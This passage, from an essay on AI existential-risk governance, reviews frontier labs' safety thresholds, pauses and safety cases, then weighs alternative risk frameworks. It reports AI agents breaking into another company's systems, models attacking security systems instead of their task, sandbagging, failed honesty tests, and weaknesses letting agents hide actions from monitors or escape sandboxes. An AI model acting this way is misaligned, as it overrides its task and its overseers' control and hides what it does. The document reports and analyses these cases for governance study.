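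That advantage disappears if nobody knows how to test for a danger. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that it considers measurable and that meet its other criteria. In 2025 it listed several more risks for further research, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This omission is awkward because a model that was good at sandbagging could appear to be below all the thresholds for other risks.

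### When the tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were again ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

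In cases like this, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. In May 2025 it activated a set called AI Safety Level 3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. The set includes classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to a short news item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It tightened security around Astra and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements.

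Further tests removed the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than the previous model. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI released Astra that month, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group.

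The two companies were following the rule that a developer should treat a model as having reached a threshold unless it can rule that out. Neither had to derive this rule from a theory of existential risk. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 tasks, and its experts agree that a dangerous model would complete at least 12 and a harmless one at most 4. If the model completes 8, the result neither proves danger nor rules it out, so the companies' rule would require safeguards, while a rule that required proof of danger would let the developer release the model as it is. The companies' rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

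The developers' rule resembles the catastrophic precautionary principle, which can forbid every option when all of them might end badly. But the developers' rule is easier to follow because it usually demands a safeguard rather than a ban. The burden of a safeguard is also easier to measure than the loss from forgoing a technology. For example, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

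No number of tests can rule out misbehavior completely. OpenAI set up simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of them, and Astra never did. If a developer ran 100 such tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through all of them without attempting an attack. Somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by running more tests, but nobody can use repeated trials to improve an estimate of extinction risk.

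The precaution was justified in Astra's case. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have worked on a Critical model for another 25 days without the stricter controls. OpenAI may still have acted late. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI had to pause work on Astra because some of that work did not meet the new standard. Astra may therefore have had Critical abilities for some time before anyone noticed. A trigger has to leave developers time to act, and a model can pass a threshold between tests.

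### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

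Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a RAND report that called the security needed to protect models from theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

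Anthropic says it could have defined the missing safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protects against that harm.

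In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people argued about whether Anthropic's pledge had ever been unconditional. One participant said that Anthropic employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did, and that the policy could have stated such a condition if there had been one.

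This criticism is strong. Anthropic can reply that it always planned to revise the policy, but reserving the right to revise a promise is different from writing a condition into it. Anthropic says it put the Level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so it never had to choose between adding them and pausing. It then removed the pledge before reaching the higher levels, where the pledge would have mattered most because the safeguards might be unavailable.

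The best defence of the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If the most careful of four equally advanced companies stops for a year and the other three carry on, the world may get the dangerous system at about the same time, from a company that takes fewer precautions. But the other companies might slow down too, or a government might take the pause seriously as a warning. A company that used this argument would have to estimate how likely these responses are, which it didn't need to do under a fixed commitment to pause.

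Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but if every company had such a clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company, and lower them again after the next careless release.

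### Who decides whether the rule applies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's competitors also rely mainly on internal bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists several Google councils that review Google DeepMind's responses, while Anthropic takes its high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

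Outsiders may not even be able to tell who is doing the work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the same month some of its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The wording leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who apply it. OpenAI may release a High or Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decided that Astra met this standard. Part of the evidence came from a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber requests in this set, a large improvement on 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have about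 a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and account monitoring. The framework does not specify how much protection the safeguards must provide together.

The companies also change the rules often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while applying it to Astra. Most of the changes OpenAI announced that month made its rules stricter. For example, it began to require monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them, and anyone checking whether it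 kept a promise has to find out which version was in force.

### What the rules stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back work several times over the following months.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July break-in and early evidence about Astra |
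| Astra work that lacked the stricter controls | From 7 August until each project met them | Possible Critical capability |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To get more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and a more secure environment |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Failed safety tests |

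Only the pause in Astra work follows clearly from the published rule, which required safeguards during development once OpenAI treated the model as Critical. The two-week pause looks more like a judgement made after an accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, but adds that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI held back the largest run for longer, following new requirements while it was still writing them.

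The September pause also followed an incident. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. This was a sensible way to decide when to restart, but no capability threshold had triggered the pause.

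The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because the reports do not establish whether a fixed pass mark or the researchers' judgement decided it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, quotes Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model had got worse in two respects and did not meet the conditions for release, which suggests a rule. However, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers, and honesty was not one of the capabilities for which the 2025 framework set thresholds. The framework may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI counts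 a Critical model's own unauthorised actions among the risks it must minimise.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is nevertheless the best evidence that an AI company will restrain itself. OpenAI acted on its own tests, before the model had reached the public, and gave up a planned product. The pauses in training are weaker evidence because they were short and OpenAI decided when to end them. After a well-publicised break-in, a company would probably stop for a while even without a safety policy, because it has a reputation to repair. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

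### Arguing that a system is safe

A threshold marks the point at which a developer should worry, but not what would show that its safeguards are good enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain in this way why their systems do not pose an unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan reconsider how the method should carry over from the safety-critical industries that have long used it.

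The developer starts with a claim, such as "training this model will not cause serious harm outside the company". It then divides the claim into parts it can support separately. It might argue that the model is unlikely to escape its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs, and that monitors would probably catch it if it did.

If the sandbox fails in one training run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 50, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 5,000, provided the two failures are independent. But if every flaw that lets a model out also hides it from the monitors, the chance is 1 in 100. A reviewer would therefore want evidence about whether the two defences share a weakness, as well as evidence about each one. OpenAI wrote that the tests it ran during its September pause had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.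 This supports the view that the defences don't share a weakness, but it doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

A full safety case might reintroduce the probability estimates that thresholds avoid. In a 2024 note, Anthropic researchers suggested that a safety case should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that anyone can calculate such a limit, but researchers can at least test some of its parts, such as how often monitors miss a simulated escape.

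OpenAI published initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 29 September 2026. According to the summary in The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers remove training tasks that accidentally reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use monitoring that can automatically stop a training run. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that behaves well only when it expects a test could make a safety case worthless. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

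OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them. The company still writes its own safety cases and decides whether to accept them.

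### Checks from outside

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for a company to drop its framework altogether. The legal definitions of these risks differ from each other and from the companies' own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets the new requirements, uses the word "systemic" to cover both the Californian and European definitions. OpenAI can comply with both sets of requirements without deciding which definition of catastrophe is right.

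Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it, so outsiders also have to check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes.

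Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers will see the reports with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms. Anthropic chooses the reviewers. In February 2026 it said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots. Illinois legislators have also considered outside checks, in SB 315.

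A law could give auditors access that a company cannot withdraw and prevent the company from delaying the audit. Auditors could then establish whether the company ran its tests, applied the safeguards it had promised and stopped when its rule required it to. They would find it much harder to judge whether the rule's threshold was in the right place. A company could pass every audit even if its threshold was too high. To show that it was, an auditor would need evidence about how a model's abilities lead to a catastrophe.

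## What would a credible replacement have to do, and do the candidates do it?

An auditor can't judge whether a company has set a threshold in the right place without knowing what would count as a catastrophe, how a model's abilities could lead to one, and how much risk is acceptable. A framework for existential risk is supposed to provide those answers. Nobody has produced a complete replacement for the standard framework, but several people have proposed parts of one. Their proposals are easier to assess once we know what a replacement has to do.

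### What to ask of a replacement

Cremer and Kemp begin their paper with questions they think the field has not answered. They ask how researchers can include people's different visions of the future, compare risks when some have much more evidence than others, and keep the threat of catastrophe from justifying dangerous measures. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2022) adds others, including how scholars should choose which risks to prioritise, why those risks should come before other global problems, and how the field can pursue a coherent scientific approach. Seven tests follow fairly naturally from these questions, though neither paper lists them.

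A replacement should say what counts as a catastrophe without using the definition to settle disputes about values. Counting deaths avoids many of those disputes, because a transhumanist and someone who hopes for a quiet agricultural future would get the same count. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster agency and the International Science Council, uses the familiar threshold of the deaths of a tenth of humanity. It reports that other researchers have proposed 10 million deaths, or the deaths of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption to systems such as food. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most about 100 million people, 5.4% of the world's population, so it meets only the lowest threshold. None of these definitions covers a permanent dictatorship that kills few people. Cremer and Kemp suggest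 specifying the dystopias that most moral views would reject, which is easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

A credible replacement should also help people compare risks when the evidence for them is unequal. Ord called his argument about AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" and still ranked AI first. He may be right, since a poorly understood danger can be large, but a number alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. It can also leave unclear which outcome is being estimated. Sundaram and Mani cite an argument that the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption is as high as 1 in 6 this century, and present this as a sign that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes is far too low. But Ord was estimating only the risk that an eruption destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an eruption could threaten civilisation without doing that. A good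 framework would separate the two outcomes and show how strong the evidence is for each.

Officials still need some way to choose when nobody can supply a usable probability. A framework might favor reversible measures, or options that do well enough in many futures. Two officials with the same evidence and aims should be able to apply it and reach similar decisions.

Response risk belongs in the same calculation as the danger itself. Suppose worldwide surveillance would lower the risk of extinction this century by 0.2 percentage points and raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 0.3. Bostrom's definition counts both as existential catastrophes, so the surveillance would raise existential risk overall, but an analyst who looked only at extinction would approve it. Governments can adopt such measures quickly. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed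 the Patriot Act, which allowed it to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecution. Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's argument that others could justifiably infringe a state's sovereignty preemptively if it decided to develop, outside any treaty, a technology that threatened extinction. If that state had nuclear weapons, attacking it might cause the catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent.

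A framework should also specify who decides which risks to accept, because otherwise the decision falls to whoever already has influence. Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are, and they want citizens to decide. Another framework could let a regulator or a treaty body decide, as long as it also specified how others could challenge the decision.

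Supporters of a replacement framework should make claims that could prove wrong, because otherwise they would have no way of discovering their mistakes. They can't test a claim about extinction by waiting for it, but they can test claims about the steps that could lead to it, such as whether closing a port for a month causes food shortages.

Finally, a replacement should keep what the standard framework got right, as Lakatos expected of a better theory. That includes a common measure for comparing different risks and Bostrom's explanation of why institutions neglect unprecedented dangers.

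No framework will pass all these tests perfectly. Cremer and Kemp accept that an inclusive definition will be somewhat ambiguous, that no assessment of risk will be complete, and that any research on the subject could make the danger worse. A fairer test is whether a candidate handles these problems better than the standard framework.

### Where the tests conflict

Neutrality about values makes it harder to rank priorities. Suppose one disease has a 10% chance of killing a billion people this century, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The first would kill 100 million people in expectation and the second 8 million, so someone who counts only people alive today should worry more about the first. Someone who also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives should worry far more about the second, because the expected loss is 10¹³ lives. A framework that takes no position on future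 people can't rank the two diseases. Its users could publish both rankings and explain why they differ. Governments could then start with any measure near the top of both lists, but they would still have to choose when they could afford only one of two measures that the lists ranked differently.

Requiring testable claims can lead researchers to overlook new dangers. In 1940, they would have ignored nuclear weapons if they had considered only risks with a track record. But considering every danger that nobody can rule out would bring back the speculation that Cremer and Kemp criticise. Researchers could require a tested claim about at least one step in each scenario, though this would still favour dangers whose early steps are easy to observe.

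Public control can also conflict with safety. A citizens' assembly needs details about a pathogen to fully judge its danger, but publishing those details could help someone make it. If officials keep them secret, the assembly has to trust the experts whose judgement it is supposed to check.

Another difficulty, which Cremer and Kemp themselves mention, is that any approach will struggle to be both comprehensive and practical. Adding response risk, political causes and the links between disasters to a model makes it more realistic, but also slower to use and harder for others to check.

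### Hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response

The most developed candidate comes from research on disasters. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people less able to withstand a hazard, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the overlap between the two, as when those houses stand in an earthquake zone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also includes the risks from people's responses.

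The damage from a volcanic eruption depends heavily on what lies near the volcano, as Beard and Hobson explain in introducing a study of smaller eruptions. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in 2010, its ash closed much of Europe's airspace for several days and cost the world economy an estimated $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was far larger but did much less economic damage. The study's researchers plotted active volcanoes alongside critical infrastructure and looked for "pinch points", places where an eruption could disrupt several global systems at once, such as shipping lanes and undersea cables.

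Suppose a volcano stands beside a strait that carries 20% of the world's traded grain. There is a 10% chance this century that a moderate eruption will close the strait for six months, and ships could carry only a quarter of that grain by another route. If the eruption happens, the world loses 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of its traded grain for those months. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives an expected loss of 1.5%.

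Nobody can stop the volcano, but governments can change the other numbers. If they built a railway that could carry half the grain, an eruption would block 10% of traded grain rather than 15%. If they instead bought half of this grain from places that don't use the strait, an eruption would block 7.5%.

Now suppose other exporters respond to the eruption by banning grain sales abroad, as several rice exporters did in 2007 and 2008, and the bans remove another 10% of traded grain. The total loss rises from 15% to 25%. Persuading those countries not to ban exports would save twice as much grain as building the railway. An analyst who studied only the volcano, or who used the three-part formula without adding the exporters' response, would miss this.

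Liu and colleagues use their formula to classify weaknesses rather than to calculate risks, partly by borrowing distinctions from law. A society can be vulnerable through omission, if it has no system to warn of a large eruption. It can be vulnerable through negligence, if competition leads farmers everywhere to grow the same few staple crops and one crop disease can threaten them all. It can also be vulnerable by intention, if an intelligence service finds a flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret so that it can attack rivals. These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. A government can fund a missing warning system, but it has to persuade the intelligence service to give up a flaw it wants to exploit.

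*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) approaches the same problem differently, classifying a risk by the critical system it affects, how the damage spreads and the failure to stop it. In their example, an asteroid becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect it, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the lack of sunlight ruins harvests. In the case of the strait, the critical system is again food, but the damage spreads through trade, and the failure is that governments had no alternative routes.

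An asteroid impact and a volcanic eruption could both threaten food supplies, so a grain reserve would help with either. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, in the version in Beard and Hobson's anthology, sets out to find such common features and show where knowledge is missing. This helps somewhat with comparing risks when the evidence for them is unequal. A government doesn't need to know which disaster is more likely before it buys a reserve, although it does need some idea of the total risk to decide how large the reserve should be.

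The main objection is that few of these disasters would come close to ending humanity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Avin's co-authors, judged in 2025 that volcanoes, asteroids and space weather have low existential potential. Sundaram and Mani put deaths from COVID-19 at 7 to 20 million, less than 0.3% of humanity. Few events in history have killed a tenth of humanity, and the Black Death is the clearest case. The example of the strait doesn't explain how losing grain would kill 800 million people. An account of failures spreading until civilisation collapses could be as speculative as one about a hostile machine.

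Liu and colleagues reply that slow declines in which many weaknesses combine, which they call "boring apocalypses", can also be fatal. They point to historical research on small shocks that destabilised already fragile societies. They worry that a single connected civilisation could fail everywhere, whereas past collapses were regional. But connection also helps people recover, since a country with a failed harvest can buy food from one with a good harvest. The historical evidence therefore supports studying how failures spread, but it doesn't show that they are likely to cause extinction.

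Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that attempts to reduce a vulnerability can create a new danger, and that the extra factors make it harder to work out what to do. They accept that some hazards would be so large that resilience would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable. Defenders of the standard framework could put a hostile superintelligence in the same group, since it might look for whatever weakness remained. Liu and colleagues barely discuss that possibility. Their tables list AI in general as a form of exposure and misaligned AI as a deliberate vulnerability, although most people would call misaligned AI a hazard. Two analysts might therefore classify the same danger differently.

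*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) revised this approach by combining research on how risks arise in connected systems with research on worst cases. Sundaram and Mani describe two additions, amplification and latent risk. Amplification increases the damage when hazards and vulnerabilities interact, as the export bans would worsen the shortage in the example of the strait. A latent risk is one that people create now but that becomes active only in some future conditions. Cremer and Kemp's example of a cooling scheme fits, because the warming it hides would return only if something stopped the spraying.

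This candidate improves how researchers assess risk but leaves most of the standard framework in place. Liu and colleagues say they are not necessarily opposed to Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom, use a similar analysis in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They ask how a disaster starts, becomes global and reaches everyone, and look for a defence at each stage. Both methods are compatible with total utilitarianism.

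### When harms from AI accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar one, in which a very powerful system escapes human control and suddenly causes a catastrophe. Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that build up and interact until society is too weak to survive a shock.

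Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. None of these would end civilisation alone. But a society would struggle to recover from a large attack on its power grids if people no longer believed official warnings, many had lost their jobs, and AI systems ran much of the infrastructure.

Whether this is a serious danger depends on how the harms combine. Suppose a society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from such an attack, and each of five trends, on its own, would raise that to 2%. If the effects add up, the five trends together raise the chance to 6%. If each trend doubles the existing risk, they raise it to 32%. A regulator who studied the trends separately would see the same five small increases in both cases.

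Kasirzadeh thinks the distinction could bring together people worried about present harms from AI and people worried about extinction, since work on present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate despite their disagreement, whereas Kasirzadeh gives them a reason to think they are partly studying the same problem. She also argues that managing accumulative risk requires many regulators who watch different parts of society and share what they learn, because a central body that inspected only the most powerful models could miss the risk.

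Critics can object that this makes the idea of existential risk too broad. Almost any social problem could weaken society a little, so people campaigning on any of these problems could claim to be preventing extinction. Societies also recover from very bad periods, and a long decline is an existential catastrophe only if something makes it permanent.

One reply is that only harms that interact strongly should count, and that researchers can look for interactions by studying smaller disruptions. For example, they could check whether places with less trust in officials recover more slowly from blackouts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, also suggests why the damage might be permanent. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supplied what those institutions needed, people could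 lose their influence and have no peaceful way to regain it.

This is a better answer to the question about permanence than a weakened power grid is, but nobody knows whether it would happen. States funded by oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and have often treated them badly, but Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy. The accumulative view includes a possibility that the standard framework could easily miss. It doesn't yet provide a way to decide how much attention to shift away from decisive risk, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that decisive risk is unimportant.

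### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that anyone could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, published a more constructive essay in 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, because these changed society over decades and people kept control of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. A new model may do well on a test long before a hospital can rely on it, and the hospital will still need to change its procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators. The paper compares this to electric power in factories. Owners gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the benefits took about 40 years to arrive, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked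 in them.

If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, by which they mean limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. They are much less keen on non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that restrictions would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave everyone dependent on the security of a few companies.

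Phishing is one of their examples. A criminal can ask a model to write a polite email inviting a colleague to open an attachment. The request looks harmless, and the model cannot tell that the attachment contains malware. Email filters and web browsers are better places to stop the attack, and they also work against phishing emails that people write themselves.

The approach is useful under deep uncertainty, because a hospital benefits from backup systems whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a state or a machine. It also gives serious weight to response risk, at least when the response is a restriction. It is less thorough about the risk of the openness it favors. If a company lets anyone download a dangerous model, it can't get the copies back.

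The strongest objection is that resilience, like Chugg's method of trying solutions and correcting mistakes, is no help after extinction. The argument about slow adoption also doesn't cover what happens inside an AI company. If a company used its models to develop much better ones, it could create a dangerous system before hospitals or factories had adopted anything. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so the danger didn't depend on how quickly customers adopted AI.

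Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary security still works against such incidents. Hugging Face survived the break-in, and the companies could fix the weaknesses that the agents had used. They have also accepted that their view has limits. In November 2025 they published a list of common ground with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that a very general and capable AI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress.

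That concession makes the position easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise it if AI systems began to improve each other quickly with little human help, or if people repeatedly failed to contain them. The break-in is some evidence against their confidence in control, but they would also expect contained incidents like it in a resilient society. Their view would be more useful if they said how many such incidents would change their minds, and how serious those incidents would have to be.

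### Aiming at viatopia

William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, would revise the standard framework, but he still thinks that effects on the far future matter greatly. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that longtermists have paid too much attention to whether humanity survives and too little to how good the future will be if it does.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and will achieve 10% of its potential value if it does. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 10% = 8% of what is possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. These figures are only an illustration, and an estimate such as 10% of potential value requires a scale for comparing whole civilisations.

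MacAskill proposed that humanity aim for a waypoint he called viatopia, rather than choose one ideal society and build it. In this state, humanity would have ended the obvious harms of the present, such as war, violence and unnecessary suffering, and made existential risk very low. It would also have a process for deliberating together before doing anything that might be irreversible, such as settling space. Critics of his earlier work thought he had a narrow vision of the future in mind, and he answered that his main aim was to keep humanity's options open and make moral progress.

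He hopes that almost everyone could accept this waypoint, whatever they want afterwards. He also suggests a more permanent arrangement in which people with different ideals live in different societies. Environmentalists could preserve the Earth's ecosystems while others built societies elsewhere, and space might have enough resources to give people with most moral views most of what they want. If people expected such an arrangement, they would have less reason to seize power for their own side.

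Cremer and Kemp's criticism of Ord's Long Reflection also applies to viatopia, since people can't decide which options to keep open without first deciding which futures are dystopias. Even the first part of viatopia, ending unnecessary suffering, raises this problem. Someone who thinks animals matter as much as people would say it had not been achieved while factory farms remained, but many other people would say it had. The separate societies would not satisfy everyone either, since a person who thinks it is wrong to create digital minds may object to anyone creating them, however far away.

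MacAskill can reply that he only needs enough agreement to reach viatopia, and that deliberation there is meant to deal with the remaining disagreements. This is a reasonable reply for questions that can wait, such as whether humanity should eventually settle other galaxies, but it doesn't help with disagreements about how to reach viatopia. A transhumanist and someone who fears new technology would disagree now about whether to slow AI down, and they can't postpone that decision until the world is safe.

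The proposal also carries a response risk. If everyone has to wait for the deliberation to finish before settling space, someone must be able to stop people who leave early. That authority could impose its own values, which is one of the outcomes MacAskill wants to prevent. He would need to explain who would control it and how people could remove it.

### How the candidates do

The table summarises the results. The first candidate includes Avin and colleagues' classification, and I assume that analysts add response as a fourth factor to Liu and colleagues' three.

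| Test | Hazard, vulnerability, exposure, response | Accumulative risk | AI as normal technology | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves contested values open | Mostly, if it counts deaths | Partly, since "collapse" needs a definition | Mostly | Partly |
| Compares risks with unequal evidence | Partly, by finding shared weaknesses | No | Partly, by asking for more evidence | No |
| Guides choices under deep uncertainty | Partly | Only by advising people to monitor more | Yes, for harms people can recover from | Partly, by keeping options open |
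| Counts response risk | Yes | Partly | Yes for restrictions, less for openness | Partly |
| Says who decides | No | Partly, by recommending many regulators | Partly, by relying on existing institutions | Names humanity as a whole, but no procedure |
| Makes claims that could prove wrong | Yes, about particular steps | Few so far | Yes | Few |
| Keeps what the old framework got right | Attention to neglected dangers | Attention to permanent loss | Little, since it relies on learning from mistakes | Nearly all of it |

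The candidates do worst at settling who makes the decisions. Sundaram and Mani find the same gap in present institutions. International law covers several individual hazards, usually inadequately, and no one is clearly responsible for the vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe. They think it is almost impossible to say who would be responsible for an unprecedented global catastrophe.

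The four candidates also serve different purposes. Liu and colleagues offer a method of assessment, Kasirzadeh describes a way disaster could happen, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a forecast and a policy to go with it, and MacAskill proposes a goal. None supplies a definition, a method and a decision rule together. Two are only about AI, so they can't help a funder compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

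### Could several partial frameworks do the job?

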